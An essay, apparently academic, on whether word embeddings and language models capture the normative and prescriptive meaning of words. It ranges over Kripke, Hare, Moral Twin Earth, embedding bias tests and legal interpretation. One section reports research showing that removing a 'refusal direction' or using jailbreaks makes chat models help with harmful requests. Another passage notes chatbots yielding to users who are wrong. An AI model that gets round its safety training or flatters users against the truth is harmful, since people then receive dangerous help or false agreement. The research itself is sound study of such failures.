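The two models are almost equal at solving problems directly, but the smaller one is much worse at writing a formula and then using it. The fall in the last column is probably due to the arithmetic rather than the step from formula to numbers, because Qwen3-32B got 45.3 per cent on the same large-number problems when it solved them directly with the values labelled for it.

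To test recursion, Barman and colleagues gave the models written instructions for adding in columns and asked them to record the state after every step. They seem to have run this test on only five of the ten models. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum 90 per cent of the time for 5-digit numbers and 39 per cent for 35-digit numbers, and the largest Llama's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to zero.

Correct sums didn't show that a model had followed the instructions. Qwen3-32B answered 90 of the 5-digit sums correctly, but only 24 of those answers came with correct steps. When asked to add 55,900 and 40,560, it wrote a zero as the next digit of the answer at every step. Under the instructions, those steps lead to 100,000, but it gave the right answer, 96,460.

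In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned six mostly very small models on addition and tested them on numbers longer than any in that training. The results for four of them were:

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
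| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

The other two, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got only about a third of the sums right even at lengths they had trained on. Labels showing which digits belong in the same column helped a great deal. With them, Qwen3-0.6B scored 72.9 per cent on numbers one or two digits longer than those in training and 34.2 per cent on numbers three or four digits longer.

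None of these models is among the strongest current systems, so the results don't show how those systems would do. They also don't show how a model would do if it could reason at length before answering or use a calculator.

I don't think any result of this kind could bear on Kripke's argument. Even if a model added 35-digit numbers perfectly, its answers would still fit a quus function that departs from plus at 36 digits. If it failed, it might mean some quus-like function, or it might mean plus and make mistakes, as most people would if they added such numbers in their heads. Barman and colleagues agree that no finite test is enough. They also count improved scores from column labels or other aids as consistent with their argument, since the aids add to the record of use, but the experiments don't test the argument if both success and failure fit it.

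The experiments measure how reliably certain models extend a procedure, which is worth knowing for its own sake. A test can also rule out a particular rival rule, such as one that gives 5 for 68 + 57. But the general argument applies to people too, so it can't show that models lack something that people have.

### Correct without being obligatory

Kripke also objects that dispositions determine what Jones *will* answer, whereas what she means by "plus" is supposed to determine what she *should* answer. Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) gives the standard explanation of this idea. If "green" means green, it follows that the word applies correctly to green things and not to others, which Boghossian calls a set of "normative truths" about how a speaker uses the word. Any account of what gives a word its meaning has to let us work out which uses are correct, and a disposition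 seems not to, since people can be disposed to use words incorrectly.

The dispute is about whether we can get from the first of these statements to the second:

- If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
- If "green" means green, then a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

Nearly everyone accepts the statement about correctness. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that the statement about obligation follows from it. In their view, correctness conditions only sort uses of a word into two kinds, such as true and false, and only a further norm could oblige anyone to prefer one kind. Anandi Hattiangadi adds that nobody could meet the obligation as stated, because there are too many green things to call them all green. Daniel Whiting avoids this difficulty by replacing "ought to" with "may".

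According to *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions*, Hattiangadi also argues that any plausible "ought" here depends on wanting to tell the truth or to communicate. Someone who wants to stay dry ought to take an umbrella when it rains, but that doesn't make rain normative. Whiting replies that a speaker who misapplies a word on a whim still breaks a semantic obligation, though not a serious one.

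Boghossian later agreed with much of this criticism. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he says that someone who means addition by "+" and wants to mislead an audience ought to give an incorrect answer. He still regards correctness as evaluative, because it involves a standard that a use can fail to meet, just as a performance of a sonata can. But he doesn't think this immediately rules out a dispositional account of meaning. The difference between how a person actually responds and how they would respond in ideal conditions might capture the standard. That brings back the problem of describing ideal conditions without mentioning what the person means.

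Ginsborg defends a third position, that speakers who use a word with understanding must regard their own uses of it as appropriate. This appropriateness is basic, and is neither a reason for acting nor a matter of truth. If she is right, no arrangement of vectors is enough for understanding unless the system that uses them can regard its own uses as appropriate in this sense.

The complaint about embeddings doesn't depend on who wins this dispute, because it requires only that words can be used incorrectly, whether or not doing so breaks an obligation. Even if Glüer, Wikforss and Hattiangadi are right that correctness is only a way of sorting uses, something still has to determine which uses of "arcane" are correct, and the counts for the word include both correct and incorrect uses.

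### Corrections in the text

A large corpus contains dictionaries, style guides, teachers' comments and arguments about usage, as well as ordinary sentences. It surely includes a statement that "arcane" doesn't mean ancient. *Normativity and correctness*, a reply to Hattiangadi, adopts the view of Wittgenstein's interpreters Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker that accepted explanations of what words mean function as rules. If so, the corpus contains rules for using words as well as a record of how people have used them.

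Word2vec makes poor use of explicit corrections of misuse. If the window is wide enough to take in the whole sentence "Arcane does not mean ancient", the program counts "ancient" once more as a neighbour of "arcane". By the formula that Levy and Goldberg derived, this raises the optimal dot product of the word vector for "arcane" and the context vector for "ancient". Repeating the correction therefore strengthens the program's association between the two words.

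A large language model can do much better, because it takes account of "not" and word order. It can define "arcane" correctly and point out the mistake in a user's draft. It has therefore learned a good deal about the standards for using words, so training on text yields more than a tally in which mistakes and correct uses count the same.

But the text also contains bad corrections. Generations of schoolteachers told pupils not to end an English sentence with a preposition, though good writers have always done so. If corrections can be mistaken, something has to determine which are right, and counting them raises the same difficulty as counting uses. Kripke's sceptic can also reply that a definition consists of more words. "Add the numbers, however large they are" won't exclude quus if we can reinterpret "add" and "large".

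### Correction by other people

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes that we stop looking for a fact about Jones alone that determines what she means. Other people say she means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and her mistakes look like slips in the same procedure. This practice is useful because, for example, someone buying five apples needs a grocer who counts in the usual way.

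This test gives mixed results for language models. Most of Qwen3-32B's answers to short sums agree with ours, so people would ordinarily say it can add. But the steps it wrote down often weren't steps in our procedure, even when the answer was right. If Jones had written such steps, her teacher would want to know how she had really got the answer.

Several recent works also locate the standard of correct use in social practice. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a machine can produce sequences that fit the rule of addition without following it, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) likewise reads Kripke's Wittgenstein as placing the standard in public practice rather than in a private mental state. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) agrees that linguistic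 norms come from the social function of language, but describes rules as models of regularities in behaviour. An embedding also models regularities, so on this view it would be closer to a rule than critics suppose. But many different models can fit the same regularities, just as plus and quus both fit the same past sums.

Appealing to the community also has difficulties. The whole community has done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask whether *everyone* means quus. A community can also agree, wrongly, that a poisonous mushroom is edible. Correction by other people explains well why using "arcane" for ancient things is a mistake, since English speakers could have used the word that way and happen not to. It explains much less well why 125 is the right answer or why the mushroom isn't edible.

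Barman and colleagues argue that even if the community supplies the standard, people and models relate to it differently. A speaker is held to a rule as part of an ongoing practice, while a model in a test is only compared with a fixed list of past judgements. This is true of tests, but people also correct models in other settings. Raters compare a model's answers during training, users object to mistakes, and developers train new versions partly in response. The philosopher Alan Millar suggests that using a word commits a person to adjusting their use if they discover that it doesn't fit the word's meaning. Chatbots often adjust when a user corrects them, but they may also give way to a user who is wrong, which suggests that some of them are deferring to the user rather than to the standard.

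If the standard for using "arcane" correctly depends on what English speakers accept and correct, it can change while a model stays the same. Suppose that over the next thirty years people come to use the word for ancient things and nobody objects any more. A copy of today's model, with the same vectors, would still classify that use as a mistake, and by then it would be wrong.

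## Do embeddings capture the prescriptive meaning of moral and legal words?

A historian could accurately list everything the Spartans called shameful without being ashamed of any of it. Some critics who call embeddings descriptive and not prescriptive think language models are in much the same position. A model's vectors may record which acts people call cruel, or even which acts are cruel, but that isn't the same as condemning cruelty or avoiding it.

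### What "good" does besides describe

The philosopher R. M. Hare drew the distinction behind this complaint in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Someone who calls a strawberry good usually conveys that it is sweet and juicy. Features like these, which lead people to call strawberries good, make up the word's descriptive meaning. The speaker also commends the strawberry as one to choose. Hare first called this part of the meaning evaluative, and later prescriptive.

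The descriptive meaning of "good" varies with the subject, since different features make a strawberry good than make a car good, but the commendation stays the same. Someone who knows nothing about cacti can't say what makes one good, but still understands that a person who calls a cactus good is commending it. Hare also argued that the features can't be the whole meaning. If "good strawberry" just meant "sweet, juicy strawberry", nobody could use "good" to commend a strawberry for being sweet and juicy, because calling it good would only repeat that it is sweet and juicy.

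Hare's best-known example, now dated, is about a missionary among cannibals. The missionary's phrase book translates one of their words as "good", but they apply it to bold people who collect a lot of scalps, while he applies "good" to meek and gentle people. Hare thinks the two sides disagree, because each commends what the other doesn't. If both words only described, the two sides would be talking about different things and would have nothing to argue about.

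An embedding could easily miss this. Suppose that someone counts the context words in both languages and already knows how to match them:

| Word | Near "praise" | Near "scalps" | Near "gentle" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "good" (missionary) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| the cannibals' word for "good" | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| "meek" (missionary) | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The missionary's "good" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "meek" and only 0.64 with its correct translation. The translation is the closer match only in the "praise" column, and cosine similarity combines that column with the others.

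However, text does contain evidence of commending, and a large language model has far more information than one column. People thank others for good deeds and tell children to be good, and a model can learn from such text that "good" commends and "cruel" condemns. But representing this information is different from commending or condemning, just as a dictionary can mark a word as derogatory without being used to insult anyone.

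Hare noticed that people sometimes use moral words in this second-hand way too. Someone who says "the proper thing would be to invite her mother" may only be reporting what other people expect, which Hare called an inverted-commas use. He distinguished this from a sincere judgement by arguing that people who sincerely think they ought to do something will do it if they can. This test is demanding, because people often seem to do what they believe is wrong. But even if a sincere judgement only *tends* to influence action, we would need evidence about what a system does as well as what its vectors represent.

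### Moral Twin Earth

Some philosophers think that moral words are much more like "water" than Hare allowed. Richard Boyd proposed in the 1980s that "good" refers to whatever property has causally regulated people's use of the word. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in 1991 with a moral version of Putnam's Twin Earth:

1. Suppose that on Earth, the property that regulates the word "right" has to do with consequences, such as how much an act adds to people's well-being.
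2. On Moral Twin Earth, people are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy. The property that regulates their word "right" has to do with duties, such as keeping promises.
3. People on both planets use the word to decide what to do and to judge each other.
4. An Earthling says that it is right to break a certain promise in order to help a stranger, and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't. On Boyd's view, the two words refer to different properties, so the speakers aren't contradicting each other.
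5. But they do seem to disagree, and about something that matters. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the property regulating a moral word doesn't fix its meaning.

In the water case, identical texts gave identical vectors for words with different referents. On Moral Twin Earth, people call different acts right, so the texts and their vectors differ from ours, yet Horgan and Timmons would say that "right" means the same thing on both planets.

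Defenders of Boyd's approach have several replies. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell point out that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by a word. Two sports fans who argue over whether a racehorse is an "athlete" may be arguing about how to use the word, and their dispute is real because it affects other questions, such as whether the horse belongs on a list of great athletes. Mark van Roojen appeals to naturalness, as Lewis did. If rightness is one of the world's natural divisions, both planets' words may refer to it, in which case people on one planet are often mistaken about which acts are right.

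If moral words refer to properties, the contrast between descriptive and prescriptive meaning weakens. "Good" then raises the same problems for embeddings as "water" does, and no extra problem about commending. On this view, moral judgements motivate people because most people care about being good, not because of what the word means. A language model could capture the full meaning of "good" without having any tendency to pursue what is good. Hare would say that such a model had missed part of the meaning. Both sides can agree that representing goodness isn't enough to make a model act well.

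### Flowers, insects and names

Word embeddings contain a good deal of information about people's likes and dislikes. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan measured it by giving each word w a score:

s(w) = average cosine of w with pleasant words − average cosine of w with unpleasant words

For example, if "rose" has an average similarity of 0.30 to pleasant words and 0.10 to unpleasant ones, its score is 0.20. If the averages for "wasp" are 0.10 and 0.25, its score is −0.15. Caliskan and colleagues compared the average score of 25 flowers with that of 25 insects and divided the difference by the standard deviation of all 50 scores. With GloVe vectors trained on web text, the flowers scored 1.50 standard deviations higher than the insects. In the same test, names common among white Americans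 scored 1.41 standard deviations higher than names common among black Americans. Psychologists had found both patterns in people by timing how quickly they sort such words into categories.

These scores roughly reflect what people like, including preferences many of them would disown. They don't measure what is good, since nobody is a worse person for having a particular name. In another test, the association of 50 occupations with female words correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in those jobs. Similar cosine calculations therefore recovered a prejudice in one case and a labour statistic in the other, and the cosines alone aren't enough to tell which is which.

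The vectors also have no disposition to do anything. If an employer's program ranked job applicants by how close the vectors for their names were to those for pleasant words, the disposition to discriminate would belong to the program, not the vectors.

### Moral directions and refusal directions

In *Large pre-trained language models contain human-like biases of what is right and wrong to do* (2022), Patrick Schramowski and colleagues looked for morality in an embedding space. They put actions into questions like "Should I ...?" and used a version of BERT to turn each question into a vector. Then they used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the vectors varied most. Actions that people consider wrong lay towards one end of this direction, and acceptable ones towards the other. Because the vectors depended on context, the method could distinguish "killing people"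 from "killing time".

The direction reflects what people call right and wrong in the training text. It would match what *is* right only as far as the writers were right. The geometry also doesn't determine which end is the good one. If a direction captures the most variation, so does its opposite, and people have to look at the actions to decide which end to label good.

Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to make a text generator less toxic by steering it away from low-scoring text. This changed what the generator was disposed to write, but the guidance came from the rule for using the score, since a programmer could have used the same vectors to steer it towards low-scoring text.

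More recent experiments on chatbots separate what a single model represents from what it is disposed to do. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found a direction in each model's activations that controls refusal. When they removed it, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness that differs from the refusal direction. Pushing a model's activations along the harmfulness direction could lead it to treat a harmless request as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing whether it classed the request as harmful. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness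 signal in place. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on how they represented harmfulness.

This is good evidence that a model can classify a request as harmful and help with it anyway. The harmfulness direction only records a classification that people taught the model, and a harmful request isn't the same as a wrong act. The refusal direction is a disposition to act, but not obviously a moral one, since the model can refuse requests it doesn't classify as harmful. A prescriptive judgement in Hare's sense would require the model to refuse *because* it classifies the request as harmful. Safety training normally creates that connection, but the experiments show that it can fail.

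### What human feedback adds

A language model that has learned only to predict text will continue a cruel speech as readily as a kind one. Training on human feedback makes some answers more likely than others, which can give the model a disposition to avoid cruelty. The exact disposition depends on what the developers asked the raters. This training may also help determine what the model's states refer to.

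*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) takes a distinction that Paul Röttger and colleagues had drawn for labelling text and applies it to feedback. In *prescriptive* annotation, developers write detailed guidelines, ask every rater to follow them, and treat disagreement as error. In *descriptive* annotation, they let raters interpret the terms themselves and treat disagreement as information. A platform that enforces a hate speech policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying how people perceive hate speech needs descriptive annotation.

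Google gave the people rating LaMDA, an early chatbot, detailed definitions of safety based on the company's own principles. Researchers at Anthropic asked people to provoke harmful answers from a model and deliberately didn't define "harmful". Some projects mix the two approaches. Kirk and colleagues quote an early paper on summarisation that calls the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, discusses averaging away the "noise" in people's labels.

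The choice affects what training aims at. Suppose that six raters out of ten prefer answer A to answer B. In direct preference optimisation, the method described earlier, the number inside σ measures how far training has shifted the model towards A. With all ten ratings in the data, the best value m satisfies

σ(m) = 0.6, so m = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

If the model started with even odds and β is 1, it ends up choosing A over B 60 per cent of the time. If the developers instead count the four dissenters as mistaken and record ten votes for A, no finite m is best, and training keeps pushing the model towards always choosing A.

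But if the finished chatbot always gives its most probable answer, it gives A every time in both cases. A chatbot that has to give one answer can't act on both sides of a disagreement among raters, even when descriptive data preserves it.

A label made under strict guidelines describes what the rater took the guidelines to require, so prescriptive annotation isn't prescriptive in Hare's sense. The developers prescribe when they choose the guidelines and decide to train the model on the labels. If raters prefer polite answers to honest ones, the same procedure will dispose the model to be polite.

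### Morality "in concept"

Some philosophers and computer scientists think feedback training takes away more than it adds. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that models already grasp morality before anyone tries to align them with human values. On their theory, a concept is the set of connections something has with other things. The concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness means and everything that means fairness, including the conflicting views people have held about it. A model trained on vast amounts of text acquires a large part of these connections. Training on feedback then "chisels away" the variety and leaves the particular values of whoever did the training.

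They discuss Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts, and imagine a similar model that outputs that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news. They suggest that we might read this verdict as a sign of a moral outlook some people really have, rather than correct the error at once. This is a sensible way to use a model to study what people call right, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether spreading fake news *is* right.

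Pock and colleagues would question that contrast, because they hold that values exist only insofar as they have a social history. Yet they also call society unfair and unjust, and say that models inherit its injustice and leave out cultures with strong oral traditions. They could reply that the text contains these criticisms too, but it also contains defences of the practices criticised, and a complete record of the argument doesn't settle who is right.

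The main objection to their claim is that someone can grasp a concept without being guided by it, as a fraudster may understand trust very well. Their own theory supports this objection, since they say that models, like society as a whole, don't prioritise one context over another and so can hold contradictory meanings at once. That may help in describing everything people have thought about fairness. But someone who has to divide an inheritance must choose one division, and a concept that includes every view of fairness supports incompatible ones.

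They accept that some alignment is necessary for practical purposes. They prefer methods like Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which developers write down moral principles and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. The method relies on the model's existing grasp of the principles, so their claim explains why it can work. People still choose the principles, and the model needs further training to follow them.

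### No vehicles in the park

Legal cases test in practice how far a record of word usage can guide a decision. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. The question matters in American courts because most Supreme Court justices are textualists, who try to read a statute as an ordinary reader would.

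Choi (2024), in *Measuring Clarity in Legal Text*, proposed using word embeddings to measure how clear a legal text is. He distinguishes two reasons why a text may be unclear: the judge may lack information, or the text itself may be indeterminate, in which case more information about language won't help. His method takes the cosine between the statute's word and the word for the disputed thing. Some of the results for "vehicle" were:

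| Word | Cosine with "vehicle" |
| --- | --- |
| car | 0.794 |
| truck | 0.688 |
| helicopter | 0.654 |
| automobile | 0.648 |
| airplane | 0.624 |
| canoe | 0.199 |
| crutches | 0.095 |

The ranking of 14 items by cosine closely matched a ranking from a survey that asked people whether each item is a vehicle, with a correlation of 0.857. In the survey, 97 per cent said a truck is a vehicle and 45 per cent said a canoe is. The cosines are therefore decent evidence of ordinary usage, at least for the word "vehicle".

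But a cut-off of 0.65 would ban helicopters from the park and allow automobiles. "Car" and "automobile" apply to almost the same things, yet their scores are 0.146 apart, while those of "automobile" and "airplane" are only 0.024 apart.

*Computational Corpus Linguistics* (Choi, 2024) criticises older methods for offering no clear dividing line between correct and incorrect meanings, but Choi's own scale has no obvious line either, and he doesn't propose a mechanical cut-off. He concludes that the text is often indeterminate in real cases. He also finds that the similarities vary substantially between large, reputable collections of text, so "ordinary meaning" depends partly on which collection one uses.

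In *Algorithmic Interpretation*, a response to Choi, Tobia (2024) tried other categories using vectors trained on Wikipedia. "Animal" had a cosine similarity of 0.607 with "dog" and 0.372 with "bear", and "color" had 0.452 with "magenta" and 0.286 with "red". But bears are as clearly animals as dogs are, and red is as clearly a colour as magenta. The scores probably reflect which words people use together, as they did for "Freud" and "psychology". The good match for "vehicle" therefore doesn't show that the method works in general.

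Tobia's other main objection is that a word's meaning depends on its context. A bicycle seems more likely to fall under "no skateboards, scooters, or any other vehicles" than under "no cars, trucks, and other vehicles", although the word "vehicles" is the same. In 2022 a federal court in Florida struck down a rule requiring masks on public transport, after closely studying the word "sanitation" in a public health statute. That word is indeterminate by Choi's method. Tobia replies that this doesn't make the statute indeterminate, because the same sentence also authorises "other measures" that the official judges necessary.

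He accepts using embeddings to challenge judges who say that a term's meaning is plain. If reasonable ways of measuring ordinary meaning give different answers, that is evidence against the judges' claim. Nyarko and Sanga use word embeddings to measure how far groups of people disagree about what a term means. Both questions are about usage, which is what the vectors record.

Gries, Slocum and Tobia (2024), in *Corpus-linguistic approaches to lexical statutory meaning*, try to get closer to the intension of "vehicle". Earlier researchers looked at which words occur alongside it, and found many for cars but none for bicycles or aeroplanes among the 50 most strongly associated. This shows what people usually call vehicles, but is a poor guide to everything the word covers. Gries and colleagues instead score a thing by its features, giving more weight to those that distinguish the category.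 A beak, for instance, is a strong sign of a bird because all birds have one and few other animals do. They estimate the weights from similarities between word vectors. Using vectors trained on text from the 1950s, they can estimate how well a Segway fits that decade's idea of a vehicle, although Segways didn't exist then. The result is still a degree of typicality, whereas a court has to decide whether or not a Segway is a vehicle.

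### Asking a chatbot

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, went further and asked chatbots directly. One case depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He argued that language models learn from how ordinary people write, in everything from novels to comment threads.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, answer that developers go on to train a chatbot on artificial instructions and on ratings of its answers. Raters may favor an answer because it is safe or concise, even if it isn't faithful to ordinary usage. In one public dataset, a model offered "ring", "wing", "king" and "stung" as rhymes for "flung". Raters gave this answer 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness, although only "stung" rhymes.

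This shows that feedback can reward bad judgements about language. Waldon and colleagues don't measure how often it makes a chatbot's answers about meaning worse, but they cite later work by Choi in which the effect of such training varied with the question and the model. They also found in their own experiment that subtle changes in a judge's prompt can produce opposite answers. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with small changes in a question's format. The judgements of the models they tested correlated at best moderately with people's.

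Waldon and colleagues do think chatbots can help by finding arguments that a judge has overlooked. The judge can assess those arguments on their merits, whereas a bare verdict about ordinary meaning is only as reliable as the process that produced it.

### From usage to a ruling

Surveys can provide better evidence of usage. *Traditional and Computational Canons* describes an experiment in which 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people interpreted the disputed words from 180 cases where a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning. Such a survey can test whether readers agree with the judge about what the words mean, but it can't establish that judges *ought* to follow ordinary meaning, which is a claim about how courts should use their power.

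The gap is widest for words that are both moral and legal. The US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". A court might ask which punishments people called cruel in 1791, which ones people call cruel now, or which ones really are cruel, as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin urged. Embeddings trained on text from the right period could help answer either of the first two questions. The court can't use them to decide which question to ask, and on Dworkin's question they are evidence only of other people's opinions.

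Even a clear word can leave the decision open. In his 1958 reply to Hart, Lon Fuller imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Almost everyone agrees that a truck is a vehicle, but whether a rule against vehicles in the park forbids the memorial depends on the rule's purpose and on whether a judge may consider it.
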